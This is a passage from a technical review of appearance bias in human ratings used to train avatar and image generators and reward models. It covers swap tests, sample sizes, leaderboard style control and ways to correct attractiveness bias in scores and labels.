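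The training method affects what the generator learns from these pairs. Wang and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which makes winners more likely and losers less likely. It acts on every difference between winners and losers, whether or not that difference influenced the label. If the generator with the best motion also smooths skin, training on its wins can teach smooth skin even when b is zero. Similarly, deformed hands could create a gender skew in image data.

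Wang and colleagues restricted the training for lip synchronisation to the area around the mouth, partly to keep out irrelevant preferences. A preference for smooth cheeks or bright eyes therefore has little chance to influence this training. But their training for motion covers the whole picture, presumably because the whole body moves.

They also tried a simpler approach, in which the winner of each pair was better on all three qualities. They report that this moderately improved picture quality but did almost nothing for motion or synchronisation, because visual fidelity is easier to learn. On automatic measures, however, the simpler approach achieved about three-quarters of the full method's gain in image quality and about half of its gain in synchronisation. The winners were also all real recordings and the losers generated copies, so picture quality may have been the most obvious difference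 between them. Still, the result is a reason for caution about any label that covers several qualities, since training may mostly improve whichever one is easiest to learn.

Models trained on human ratings can influence an avatar generator even earlier, when they are used to select its training footage. *Kandinsky S2V 1.0* (2026), which introduces an open avatar generator, filtered part of its video collection with Q-Align, a model that predicts human quality ratings, and kept only videos that scored above 4.0. The filter was meant to remove blurred lips and hands. HeyGen uses Q-Align both to select footage and to evaluate results, and in its evaluation four of the five generators scored higher than the real recordings. Q-Align may therefore be giving higher scores to polished video. Neither team reports testing whether it also gives higher scores to attractive faces.

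### Putting every expression on the same 3D face

Chen and colleagues designed their data collection to address appearance bias. They argue that raters confuse how realistic or appealing a face looks with how good its expressions are, so the labels reflect the face's appearance. They give this as a reason for their method but did not measure it.

Their system generates the facial reactions of someone listening to another person. For each speaker, it produced four candidate reactions, and the researchers added the real listener's recorded reaction. They rendered all five on a 3D face with a fixed shape, which removes differences in beauty and should also stop annotators from recognizing the real reaction by its photographic look. Annotators scored each reaction on the four qualities. The researchers then combined the scores and used the highest- and lowest-scoring reactions as a training pair.

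Even with the face fixed, the expression could cause a halo effect. A pleasant smile might raise the scores for empathy, engagement and naturalness together, which would make them closer to one opinion than to separate judgments. Raters were asked to judge the expression, so this isn't appearance bias. But it could reward smiling at the wrong moment. Chen and colleagues show an older system smiling while the speaker talks about people who weren't sober.

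In a test with 25 people, preference training improved their system on all four qualities. Appropriateness rose from 3.2 to 4.5 out of 5, and empathy from 3.4 to 4.1. The researchers did not collect a second set of labels on photographic faces, so we can't tell how much bias the 3D face removed. A plain 3D face, like the stick figure in the gesture experiments, could also hide small differences in movement, such as those around the eyes that separate a polite smile from a warm one.

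Wu and colleagues go further in keeping appearance out. Their raters also watched rendered 3D faces, but the reward model receives numbers describing the facial motion, face shape and sound instead of the rendered picture. The generator they tuned with it outputs only motion, so it couldn't have learned to produce a prettier face even if the raters had wanted one.

They tested how well the reward model predicted people's choices when they removed parts of its input. With the full input, it was right on 94.03% of the test pairs. Without the shape of the face, it was right on 93.95%, which makes sense because the shape was the same in both clips. Without the sound, it was still right on 93.79%, which is more surprising because the raters had to judge which motion suited the speech better.

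This resembles the gesture studies in which raters mistook lifelike motion for motion that fit the speech. The raters here may also have mostly judged how the motion looked. But an existing measure of lip synchronisation predicted 89% of the same choices, so the clips that looked better generally matched the speech better too, and we can't tell from the labels alone whether raters chose them for their looks or for that match. The reward model may also have learned to recognise the four generators by their style of movement.

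Another way to avoid appearance bias in the labels is to have no raters. In *Avatar Forcing*, Ki, Jang and colleagues (2026) built their preference pairs automatically. In each pair, the preferred motion came from a real person in conversation, and the rejected motion came from a model that had no information about the other speaker. They represented motion separately from identity, so the training did not compare people's looks. This method assumes that the real person always reacted better, but Ki and colleagues point out that people in listening datasets are often stiff and inexpressive.

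### Whole products and feedback from users

Someone who talks to an assistant with a face experiences the face, the voice, the words and the delay before each reply all at once, so a comparison between two such products can't isolate the effect of any one of them.

In a 2026 study by Avatar Arena, a benchmarking programme, 80 people each made up a story with an avatar from the company Tavus and another with one from its competitor Anam. They preferred Tavus, which had paid for the study, by 62.5% to 37.5%. The organisers roughly matched the two personas for gender, age and background, but the avatars, voices and turn-taking systems came from different companies. Participants also rated the Tavus avatar as more empathetic, which could be due to its face, tone of voice or choice of words. The most common reason they gave for their preference, cited by 29 of the 80, was that their favourite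 seemed natural or realistic, which could describe either a face or a conversation.

A thumbs-up from a user of a live assistant has the same problem. Even if the button sits beside a particular answer, the user was looking at a face while hearing that answer. It is unclear how much of this feedback developers use for training. HeyGen's product has served millions of requests, but the company states that its preference pairs come from its own annotation system. None of the other training methods described above relies on ratings from people using a live assistant. Companies that run assistants with faces may handle feedback differently, so the rest of this argument is about what would happen if they trained on it.

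If every user sees the same face, the face gives no answer an advantage over another. It can bias comparisons when it varies along with something else. Suppose 60% of rated answers get a thumbs-up, and the company then releases a new language model and a more attractive avatar on the same day. If the new face adds 0.3 on the Bradley-Terry scale and the answers are no better, the share rises to 67%, and the company may credit the new model with the improvement.

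Letting users design the face could cause a similar problem if they then feel more rapport with the assistant, as the companion-chatbot experiment tentatively suggested. These users may also talk to it for longer and press the button more often, which would give them more weight in the pooled data.

Training only on the text of the answers would not fully avoid this, because an assistant's face usually comes with a persona that affects how it writes. If the most popular face belongs to a character who flatters users and uses their first names, a reward model could learn to score flattery and first names more highly.

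## How can appearance bias be detected?

The most direct way to detect appearance bias is to swap the faces beside two answers and see whether raters' choices change. Researchers who have only votes that were already collected can measure how the outputs look and add those measurements to the ranking model, but this requires stronger assumptions. In a generated portrait, the face is part of the output, so researchers have to compare edited, matched or unedited pictures.

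### The swap test

A developer who wants to know whether face F gives an assistant an advantage over face G can run a swap test:

1. Take two answers to the same question, A and B. Prepare one screen that shows A with F and B with G, and another that shows A with G and B with F. Keep the wording, voice and layout the same.
2. Show each rater one of the two screens, chosen at random, and choose at random which answer goes on the left.
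3. Ask about the target quality, for example "Which answer is more accurate?", and record the choice.
4. Repeat this with other answers and other faces, in random order. Don't show a rater the same two answers twice, because they may repeat their earlier choice or guess the purpose of the test.
5. Compare how often A wins on the two screens.

Suppose A wins 70% of the time with F, the face that raters favour, but only 50% after the swap. To separate quality from appearance, convert each win rate p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which reverses the logistic function in the Bradley-Terry formula. The log-odds are 0.85 for 70% and 0 for 50%. The appearance term helps A on one screen and hurts it equally on the other:

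quality + appearance = 0.85

quality − appearance = 0

Both terms are therefore about 0.42. If the faces were equally appealing, A would win about 60% of the time. The face affects the result as much as A's better quality does, which is why the swap produces a tie.

The developer can also count how often the answer with F wins, which requires no algebra. In this example, that answer wins 70% of the time when it is A and 50% when it is B, or 60% overall. If the faces made no difference, it would win 50% overall.

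Randomising the sides matters because some raters favour one side of the screen. If F were always on the left, a preference for the left would look like a preference for F. In March 2026 Arena, the company that runs Chatbot Arena, began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons between two models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left. Zilinskas and colleagues found no such bias on Compar:IA, where one side won 49.94% of votes.

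The calculation assumes that raters can tell good answers from bad equally well on both screens. To check this, the developer can add screens that show both answers with the same face. If A wins 65% of the time when both have face F and 55% when both have face G, the log-odds are 0.62 and 0.20, so s, raters' ability to tell the answers apart, would be about three times as large with F.

An effect of appearance is easiest to detect when the answers are close in quality. An appearance term of 0.42 moves A's win rate between 40% and 60% if the answers are equally good, but only between 86% and 93% if A would otherwise win 90% of the time. The developer could even use the same answer on both sides, but raters who have no other basis for choosing may then rely on the face more than they normally would. To learn how much appearance matters in practice, the developer should use answers that differ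 as much as real ones do.

Because the developer assigns the faces at random, a swap test can show that exchanging F and G changed the choices, but not which difference between the faces caused the change. F may look younger, friendlier or better lit than G as well as more attractive.

### How many comparisons a test needs

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a formula for the number of independent choices needed to distinguish a win rate from 50%:

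n ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² / (4δ²)

δ is the distance from 50%, z₁ is 1.96 for the usual 5% significance level, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Telling 55% from 50% takes about 785 comparisons, or 1,051 for 90% power. At 80% power, detecting the 60% in the swap example would take about 196 comparisons, and detecting 52% would take about 4,900.

When two answers are equally good, an appearance term of 0.2 means that raters choose the one with the favored appearance 55% of the time. A test with 200 comparisons would have only a 29% chance of detecting an effect of this size, so a developer who finds nothing has learned little about whether faces matter. Lee makes the same point about comparisons between models, where an inconclusive result often means the test was too small.

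Lee suggests estimating δ from a pilot of 30 to 100 choices. In one of the paper's examples, a pilot of 50 choices has a win rate of 56%, which implies that the full test needs 731 choices. But the standard error of that win rate is about seven percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 50% or 65%. It is safer to decide in advance what size of bias would matter and plan the test to detect it.

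The formula also assumes that the choices are independent, which they aren't if each rater gives many labels, because someone who likes F may choose it repeatedly. The standard correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of labels per rater and ρ is the correlation between labels from the same rater. With 20 labels per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the number of comparisons needed rises from 785 to about 1,530, which requires 77 raters. The public Compar:IA data don't identify users, so nobody can make this correction for those votes.

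Using too few faces causes a similar problem, and recruiting more raters doesn't solve it. Suppose the more attractive face wins 55% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of five percentage points between pairs of faces. The correlation (ρ) between labels on the same pair is then 0.01, so labels on one pair can never provide more information than 100 independent comparisons (1/ρ). A test of attractive faces in general would need at least eight pairs. With 20 pairs, it would need about 1,280 labels.

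### Adjusting for appearance in old votes

A swap test requires new labels. To look for bias in votes that already exist, researchers can add a measured feature to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A over B) = logistic(score of A − score of B + γ × feature gap)

The coefficient γ measures how strongly the feature, such as a face's attractiveness, is associated with winning. The best-developed example is style control, which Li and colleagues introduced on Chatbot Arena to adjust for length and formatting. They divide the difference between two answers' feature values by the sum of those values, so answers of 500 and 520 tokens (word fragments) have a length gap of only 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens have a gap of 0.33. They then standardise the gaps.

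The original version of LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) lists the coefficients. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports coefficients from 2025 for a model that also includes emoji and tone. The table compares both sets with results from two other sites. Each site may measure the features differently, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Site | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
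|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2025 | 0.238 | 0.020 | 0.029 | 0.014 |
| *RSI Arena* | 0.17 | 0.29 | No effect | 0.22 |
| Compar:IA, full adjustment (converted from odds) | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

A coefficient of 0.249 means that, between otherwise equal models, an answer one standard deviation longer on this scale wins about 56% of the time. Length had by far the largest coefficient on Chatbot Arena, but lists and bold text had larger ones in *RSI Arena*. A coefficient for attractiveness might also differ between sites, so it would be unwise to measure it on one and use it on another.

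The coefficients also depend on what else is in the statistical model. On Compar:IA, one standard deviation more bold text goes with 27% higher odds of winning when bold text is the only formatting feature in the model. Zilinskas and colleagues found that this falls to 19% when they add other formatting, and to 11% when they also add length and language. Long answers tend to have more formatting of every kind, so the coefficient for bold text partly reflects length and other formatting when the model leaves them out. Attractive faces may likewise tend to be young, smiling and well lit, so the coefficient for attractiveness would depend on which of these the analyst included.

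Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. Code blocks made no detectable difference on Compar:IA overall, but in an exploratory analysis they were associated with 13% higher odds of winning in coding tasks and 6% lower odds in writing tasks. An attractive face could likewise help an assistant in one kind of task and hurt it in another.

Formatting may matter less in longer conversations with assistants. In the full model, bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds after a single user message but only 3.1% higher odds after several. Users chose whether to continue, so this doesn't prove that conversation length caused the difference. Researchers could test whether longer conversations reduce the effect of faces by randomly assigning conversation length.

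Leaderboards have adapted style control in different ways:

- In August 2025, Arena stopped using it by default on its search leaderboard, because style had different effects there.
- In May 2026 it added a term for the left-side bias and another for a tendency to favour models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the conversation.
- Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that also adjusts for loading time.
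- *MedArena* (2026), which compares models using clinicians' preferences, adjusts for whether an answer contains citations.

Loading time is not part of an answer's quality, but citations may well be part of a good medical answer, so adjusting for them could remove something clinicians were right to value.

The closest precedent for adjusting for facial attractiveness is LMArena's adjustment for tone. Tone can't be counted the way bold text can, so the researchers had a language model classify each answer on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. A model could score the attractiveness of faces on an image leaderboard in the same way.

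It is hard to tell whether such adjustments make a ranking more accurate. When Zilinskas and colleagues switched on style control on the live Compar:IA leaderboard in July 2026, GPT-5.3 rose from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium fell from 2nd to 28th. They thought the new ranking looked more plausible, but only because they already expected GPT-5.3 to do well. For a better test, they compared the rankings from their own analysis with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For the 38 models on both lists, the correlation was 0.72 without adjustment, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment. In *RSI Arena*, the correlation between human ratings and benchmark progress was 0.73 before style control and 0.72 after it.

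### When looks and quality have a common cause

This method gives the wrong answer if something the analyst hasn't measured affects both appearance and quality. Li and colleagues give the example of explaining the reasoning behind an answer, which makes the answer longer and may also make it better. Part of the coefficient for length then reflects quality.

The same can happen with portraits. Suppose raters judge only fidelity and ignore beauty, so b is zero. When a generator renders a face cleanly, the picture has fewer flaws and the face looks more attractive. If faces that are one standard deviation more attractive are also 0.3 better in fidelity on average, the fitted coefficient for attractiveness will be about 0.3, even though the raters have no appearance bias.

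A common cause can also hide a real bias. Suppose raters favour attractive faces by 0.3, but the generator makes faces attractive by smoothing their skin, which reduces fidelity enough to lower ratings by 0.3. The coefficient on attractiveness would then be about zero. More votes would make these estimates more precise but no more accurate. The analyst would need to measure fidelity separately, for example by having trained checkers count flaws, or to vary attractiveness experimentally.

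If an assistant always has the same face, the formula can't separate the effect of the face from that of the assistant. Adding 0.5 for the face and subtracting 0.5 from the assistant's own score gives exactly the same predictions as ignoring the face. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025) describes software that can instead use features to explain the differences between contestants' scores. This would give an estimate, but what looks like the effect of a company's better artwork could be the effect of its better engineering.

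Adjustment can also remove part of the effect that researchers want to measure. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) studied how training a model's response style affected disclosures in its answers. The training also made the answers about ten times shorter, so adjusting for length removed some of the training's effect. The researchers therefore dropped the adjustment, instructed the models to write answers of 100, 200, 400 or 800 characters, and compared the answers by assigned length rather than actual length. Varying the assigned length reproduced most of the difference in disclosures, though this doesn't prove that the original training worked through length. Similarly, if fine-tuning makes a generator's faces prettier, comparing equally attractive pictures from before and after would hide part of the fine-tuning's effect.

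### Testing reward models with images

Researchers can test a reward model by giving it pictures that differ in a known way, which doesn't require recruiting raters. The three common kinds of picture have different weaknesses.

| Pictures | What they can establish | What they can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Edited faces | Strengthening an edit changes the score | The edit also changed age, skin or picture quality |
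| Matched image sets | Scores differ between groups in otherwise similar pictures | The groups also differ in hair, jewellery or background |
| Real photographs | Scores go with a feature even without editing or generation | Attractive people had better light, cameras or styling |

A reward model normally gives the same picture and caption the same score every time, so the uncertainty comes mainly from the choice of faces and captions. Mannering and colleagues scored 16,000 edited images, but these came from only 100 faces, and a different 100 might give somewhat different results.

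The study's main measure was the correlation between the strength of an edit and the score. This shows how closely the two move together but not how much the score changes, so a tiny but steady rise would produce a high correlation. To show whether an edit matters in practice, researchers can compare the scores of different versions of the same face and convert the difference into a predicted win rate.

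Researchers should also edit something irrelevant by a similar amount, as Xu did by changing the brightness of everything except the skin. Without that control, Xu could have mistaken the edited photographs' lower scores for a preference about skin tone.

Matched image sets suit questions about groups, but no set can change only a person's race, as Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge. They standardised the scores within each collection to compare the sizes of differences across reward models. They also tested many captions, each at the 5% significance level. About one caption in 20 would show a significant difference by chance alone, so a consistent pattern across captions is better evidence than any single result.

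Their sets varied in race and gender, and some also in age or pose, but none was designed to vary in attractiveness. The pairs of photographs with and without a beauty filter from Gulati and colleagues' halo-effect experiment would be a useful starting point for a set that does.

Real photographs avoid the flaws that editing software introduces, but they are unfamiliar to reward models trained only on generated images. If such a model shows no preference among photographs, it may just handle unfamiliar images badly. Even for HPSv3, which was trained on both, a correlation between attractiveness and score across photographs of different people can't show that changing someone's attractiveness would change the score.

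### Measuring attractiveness

All these methods except a simple swap of two faces need some measure of attractiveness. It is better to have a separate group rate the faces than to ask the people who rank the pictures. If the same people rank first, as in the portrait experiment, their choices may influence their ratings, and if they rate attractiveness first, they may pay more attention to it when they rank.

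A separate group's ratings match each rater's own taste less closely, which tends to make a real bias look smaller. If two people's ratings of the same faces correlate at 0.4, using one other person's ratings would shrink the estimated effect to roughly 40% of its true size. Averaging nine people's ratings would raise this to about 86%.

Researchers usually need a trained predictor to rate the attractiveness of thousands of generated images. Mannering and colleagues trained DINOv3, a general image model, on the attractiveness labels of CelebA and SCUT-FBP5500. The predictor matched the label (attractive or not) for 81% of the CelebA photographs held back from training.

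That level of error matters when researchers use the predictor to sort faces into two groups. If the groups are equal in size and the errors are random, 19% of each group belongs in the other. A true difference of 10 points between the groups' win rates would then appear as about 6 points. Random errors matter less when researchers average attractiveness over 5,000 images, because the errors largely cancel out.

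Systematic errors don't cancel out. The researchers acknowledge that the predictor reflects the judgments of particular annotators, not an objective property of faces. If those annotators tended to call young women attractive, a bias towards youth or femininity could look like a bias towards beauty. The 81% figure applies to photographs, and the predictor may be less accurate on generated faces.

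A model that predicts attractiveness may also give a person a higher score because the picture is better. Researchers can check this by blurring a photograph or changing its lighting and scoring it again. If the score falls, adjusting for predicted attractiveness would also remove some of the effect of picture quality, which raters were asked to judge.

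## How can appearance bias be reduced?

Developers can reduce appearance bias before raters see any outputs, while raters are judging them, or after the labels are collected. Acting early is usually safer, because a later correction needs an estimate of how attractive each face is, and that estimate may also reflect picture quality. But early remedies can't repair existing datasets, and several don't suit portraits.

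### Before labelling

The simplest remedy is to hide the avatar from raters. They can judge which of two answers is more accurate from the transcripts alone, so no appearance cue can affect the label. However, traces of the persona may remain in the wording, and transcripts leave out things that matter to users. For example, a table reads well but makes little sense when an avatar speaks it.

Appearance can be hard to hide when raters are judging gestures or portraits. Gesture researchers can blur the face, but they have to show some kind of body, and in a portrait the face is what the rater has to judge. A developer could instead pair portraits whose faces are about equally attractive, so that neither has much of an advantage. This requires a measure of attractiveness and means discarding some pairs. But random errors in the measure would only make the matches less close, whereas errors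 in a later correction would change the scores themselves.

If raters need to see an avatar, a developer can give every system the same one, as the GENEA organisers do. The shared avatar favours neither side of a comparison, although it can still affect how well raters tell good from bad. It works less well when raters score one answer at a time, because no single face is neutral for everyone. In the job-interview experiment by Lau and colleagues, participants were more likely to suspect ethnic bias when the interviewer was of another race. Such a reaction would affect a single rating, but would largely cancel out when raters compare two answers with the same face. It would be sensible to use several faces across the study, with the same face for both answers in each pair, and check whether the results depend on the face.

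A third option is to assign faces to answers at random. In the first worked example, this left the better answer with 59% of votes, compared with 60% without appearance bias. Because the lead is slightly smaller, a developer needs about a fifth more votes to show that the answer is better, but can use the same votes to estimate b, the effect of appearance on choices.

Randomly assigning pictures suits rankings and text-only reward models, but not a reward model that also processes the picture, because each individual label is still as biased as before.

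The case for these three remedies rests mostly on arithmetic and on gesture research. None of the experiments on assistants with faces compared them.

### Instructions and separate scores

Developers should tell raters which quality to judge and list the faults that count against it. Röttger and colleagues' detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement among raters about hate speech, and asking about fidelity instead of aesthetic preference seems to have reduced attractiveness bias in the portrait experiment. Mannering and colleagues consider this wording effect more durable than their mathematical correction because better wording keeps some of the bias out of the labels. That is a good reason to prefer changing the wording, but the evidence that it reduces attractiveness bias is one comparison within a sample of 47 people.

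Another suggestion is to ask raters to score each quality separately. The best evidence for this comes from research on text. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers check 900 outputs for ten types of error, such as factual mistakes and repetition, and another group give each output an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score far more than factual errors did, so a developer who cares about accuracy learns more by asking raters about it directly.

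But asking separate questions did not fully separate the judgments. As an attention check, the researchers included some answers that a model had written for a different request. These answers were irrelevant but no less likely to be true, yet the crowdworkers reported more factual errors in them. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a quick overall opinion of an answer and let it influence each score, which is the halo effect.

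In a second experiment, researchers used hidden instructions to make models write assertively or cautiously, and checked a subset of the answers themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors, and missed more of them when the answer was assertive. An attractive or authoritative-looking avatar might have the same effect as an assertive tone, but this experiment did not include faces.

They also report a priming effect, so the order of the questions can matter. A developer who wants both detailed scores and an overall preference could ask different people for each. Yet ImageRewardDB's raters scored faults before ranking, and the resulting reward model was the least biased towards attractive faces. Priming may have helped there by making the raters pay more attention to faults. Giving the fault questions to a random half of the raters would test this.

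### Who does the rating

Using a varied group of raters does little to reduce appearance bias, because it cancels out only biases that differ between people, and a preference for attractive faces is widely shared. In *Examining the "attractiveness halo effect" across cultures*, people in 45 countries across 11 world regions rated 120 faces, and attractiveness ratings correlated positively with ratings of most socially desirable personality traits. *Cultural and Gender Influences on Facial Attractiveness* reports that Japanese and American raters broadly agreed about which faces were attractive, although they responded to different features and the Americans used more of the rating scale.

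Using varied raters should help more with ethnicity and gender, since reactions to them may depend on who is looking. If some raters favour an avatar because it resembles them and others mark it down, the effects will largely cancel out in a balanced group, but may not in a group from one country.

Labellers' attitudes to AI can also affect their judgements, even when the question has a correct answer. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) describes an experiment in which people checked emissions tables that an AI system had already labelled. Those who liked AI less were more accurate because they corrected more of its mistakes. Developers who recruit mainly AI enthusiasts may therefore get worse labels for accuracy. The experiment doesn't show that sceptics are less swayed by faces, and some may mark an avatar down simply for being artificial.

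### A protocol for an assistant with a face

A developer can combine these remedies by collecting three kinds of label and keeping them apart.

| Stage | What raters compare | What the labels are for |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Two written answers, without names, faces or voices | Training and ranking the language model |
| Standard face | The same answers, both spoken by one avatar in one voice | Checking how the answers work in speech |
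| Full product | Recordings of the same answers, each with its own face, voice and delay | Choosing the avatar, voice and design |

Raters at every stage say which answer is more accurate. With the standard face, they also say which answer is easier to follow. With the full product, they also say which assistant they would rather use, and they may consider its appearance. Each stage has its own raters, so nobody repeats an earlier judgment.

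Suppose assistant A wins 60% of accuracy votes on the transcripts, 60% with the standard face and 45% as a full product. The log-odds are 0.4, 0.4 and −0.2. The words are identical in all three tests, so the drop of 0.6 must come from the faces, voices and delays, and the developer should not train the language model on the accuracy labels from the full-product test. If A instead won only 55% with the standard face, the avatar probably distracted raters and roughly halved s.

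A developer needs about 1,530 independent labels at each stage to detect a fall from 60% to 55% between two stages with 80% power. A small company might therefore collect a full set of labels only for the transcript stage and use the other two stages for occasional checks.

None of the experiments discussed here has tested the proposed protocol as a whole. Its main advantage is that it records a preference for a face in a label about the product rather than in the label about the answer.

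### Subtracting attractiveness from the score

For reward models that developers have already trained, Mannering and colleagues propose adjusting the scores. They want the adjusted scores to reveal as little as possible about how attractive a face is, which they measure with mutual information. The mutual information between attractiveness A and score S is

I(A; S) = sum over all a and s of p(a, s) × log [ p(a, s) / (p(a) × p(s)) ]

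Here p(a, s) is the share of images with attractiveness a and score s, p(a) is the share with attractiveness a, and p(s) is the share with score s. If attractiveness and score are unrelated, p(a, s) equals p(a) × p(s), so every logarithm is zero and the total is zero.

Suppose half the faces are attractive and half the images get a high score. If attractive faces get half of the high scores, the mutual information between attractiveness and score is zero. If they get 80% of the high scores, it is 0.28 bits, and if they get all of them, it is 1 bit.

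Mutual information detects curved relationships that a correlation could miss entirely. For example, in the experiment by Makowski and colleagues, women tended to judge a face real if they found it either attractive or unattractive.

The adjusted score S' is

S' = S + b0 × A + b1

and the researchers choose the two numbers b0 and b1 to minimise

(S' − S)², summed over the images, + λ × I(A; S')

The squared term keeps the new scores close to the old ones, and the other term penalises any remaining link with attractiveness. λ sets the balance between them, and the researchers used eight times the variance of the scores. If a reward model favours attractive faces, b0 will be negative. (These two numbers are separate from the b in the Bradley-Terry formula.)

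They generated 10,000 images with each of five image generators, using prompts that didn't mention attractiveness. For each pair of generator and reward model, they calibrated the adjustment on 1,000 images and tested it on the other 9,000. The table shows the correlation between predicted attractiveness and reward score before and after the adjustment.

| Reward model | FLUX.2 | LongCat | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Z-Image |
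|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 0.19 → 0.03 | 0.24 → 0.03 | 0.13 → 0.04 | 0.23 → 0.08 | 0.25 → 0.11 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.10 → −0.01 | 0.26 → 0.06 | 0.24 → 0.08 | 0.29 → 0.07 | 0.26 → 0.10 |
| HPSv3 | 0.09 → −0.01 | 0.25 → 0.11 | 0.35 → 0.09 | 0.33 → 0.09 | 0.17 → 0.04 |
| MPS | 0.07 → 0.00 | 0.21 → 0.07 | 0.17 → 0.07 | 0.17 → 0.02 | 0.31 → 0.00 |

The paper's main example is HPSv3 with Stable Diffusion 3.5, where the correlation fell from 0.33 to 0.09. The correction is small and easy to apply. According to the formula, a face one standard deviation more attractive than average would lose about a quarter of a standard deviation in score. The old and new scores would still correlate at about 0.97, and if both follow a bell curve, about 8% of randomly chosen pairs would change order.

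### What the correction leaves undone

The correction does not change the labels, so a new reward model trained on them will have the same bias. For this reason, Mannering and colleagues call it a partial remedy. They did not train or tune any generator on the corrected scores, so it is unknown whether doing so would stop faces from becoming younger and prettier. The generator might instead learn to make faces that people find attractive but that do not score highly on the attractiveness predictor.

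The method minimises mutual information, but the reported results are correlations. A straight-line adjustment can't remove a curved relationship, and a correlation may not reveal one, so some dependence on attractiveness could remain unnoticed. Reporting the mutual information before and after the adjustment would have been more informative.

The results also rely on the predictor's measure of attractiveness, which may not fully match people's own ratings. Suppose the two correlate at 0.8, and the reward model responds to what people see. If the reward model's scores correlate at 0.33 with the predictor's output, removing that correlation entirely would still leave a correlation of about 0.16 with people's ratings.

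The calibration changes which of a generator's pictures score best but hardly changes the generator's place in a ranking by average score, which is a problem for leaderboards. Adding b1 to every score doesn't affect the mutual information, so b1 depends only on the squared term, which keeps the average score the same. Since the researchers calibrated each generator separately, a generator that draws unusually attractive faces keeps its higher average. To correct the ranking, a developer would have to fit one pair of numbers to images from all the generators together.

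It is also unclear whether the corrected scores measure quality better. Work on answer length suggests a way to test this. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) adjusted the scores of 33 text reward models for length, then checked how often they picked the better of two answers on a standard benchmark. Accuracy improved for nearly all of them. A similar test for faces could use portraits whose flaws trained checkers had counted. It would check whether the corrected scores favor the portrait with fewer flaws more often than the original scores do.

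### Correcting the reward model during training

A developer can also apply the penalty while training the reward model. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, did this for length, formatting and flattery in text. They added a small classifier that predicts which of two answers is longer from the reward model's internal representation of them. They then trained the reward model to predict people's choices while making the classifier's task as hard as possible. For faces, the classifier could predict which of two portraits is more attractive.

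In their formatting experiment, they added false labels to the training data. In about 0.7% of the pairs, the label rated a bold version of an answer above the same answer in plain text, and in 1.4% it rated a list version above the plain one. An ordinary reward model trained on this data preferred bold text 89% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. With the penalty, these figures fell to 51% and 52%. A small share of biased labels can therefore have a large effect on a reward model when the two outputs differ in no other way.

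Deleting the biased examples also brought both figures close to 50%, but accuracy fell by 4 to 8 percentage points in every category of a standard benchmark. Li, Cheng and colleagues conclude that simple deletion damages what the model learns. The contaminated pairs were artificial and made up about 2% of the data. If they deleted only those pairs, the drop is surprisingly large, and chance differences between training runs may have contributed to it. With the penalty, accuracy rose in three categories and fell in one, from 98% to 93%.

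Length bias was harder to correct: the correlation between length and score fell only from 0.53 to 0.47. The researchers then trained language models with the corrected reward model, a step missing from the work on faces. In one comparison, answers averaged 679 tokens, against 754 for the original language model, and average benchmark accuracy rose from 62.8% to 66.2%. This makes it plausible that a corrected reward model for images could improve a generator, but that would need to be tested.

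### Curated preference data

Another approach is to change the labels. Cai and colleagues did this for gender by creating two sets of artificial labels, one in which the man always won and one in which the woman always won. The labels that favoured women made the generated videos much less male-dominated.

They deliberately did not train a neutral reward model, arguing that it would reinforce the generator's strong male skew. A neutral reward would probably leave the skew unchanged rather than reinforce it, but either way it would not correct it. Training with an unbiased reward model can therefore still produce a biased generator if the generator was already skewed.

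They suggest mixing the two kinds of labels to find the proportion that gives the most balanced output. However, even after tuning with labels that always favoured women, 65% of the people in the videos were men, so no mixture is likely to reach an even split without longer or stronger tuning. A developer who looked only at this average would miss the variation by ethnicity, since men made up 55% of the East Asian people but about 70% of the Black and Middle Eastern people.

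The same idea could work for attractiveness. A developer could pair portraits with beauty-filtered copies of themselves and label each version the winner half the time. This would teach a reward model that attractiveness doesn't matter when nothing else differs. The filter would have to leave fidelity unchanged, or the labels would also teach the model to ignore real flaws.

Cai and colleagues warn that anyone who can reduce a skew in this way can also create one, for instance to exclude a group from generated videos. They argue that developers should consult the affected communities before deciding what counts as fair representation. An even split between men and women may suit videos of people reading, but it would be wrong for a documentary about a convent.

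### Replacing human raters with models

Using AI models as raters, as developers increasingly do, doesn't avoid human weaknesses in judging faces. In *Beauty and the Bias*, Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues (2025) gave seven open multimodal models (which process text and images) the pairs of photographs, with and without a beauty filter, from the earlier experiment on human raters. The models had to choose between two descriptions of the person, such as "confident" or "insecure", in 91 scenarios covering jobs, traits and social conditions. The researchers varied the order of the options to cancel out any preference for one position.

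The filter significantly changed the answers in 84% of scenarios on average, according to the paper's detailed results (the abstract gives 86%). For 33 pairs of good and bad traits, the figure was 93%, and the filtered face nearly always got the better trait. The effect was stronger for women's faces in all seven models.

These percentages count statistically significant differences, but with 462 people in a test, even a small difference can be significant. The study used small models, with 4 to 13 billion parameters, because the licence for the photographs forbade sending them to commercial services. The strongest current models may behave differently. The models judged people, as in the older psychology experiments, so the study doesn't show that a model would prefer an answer because of the face beside it.

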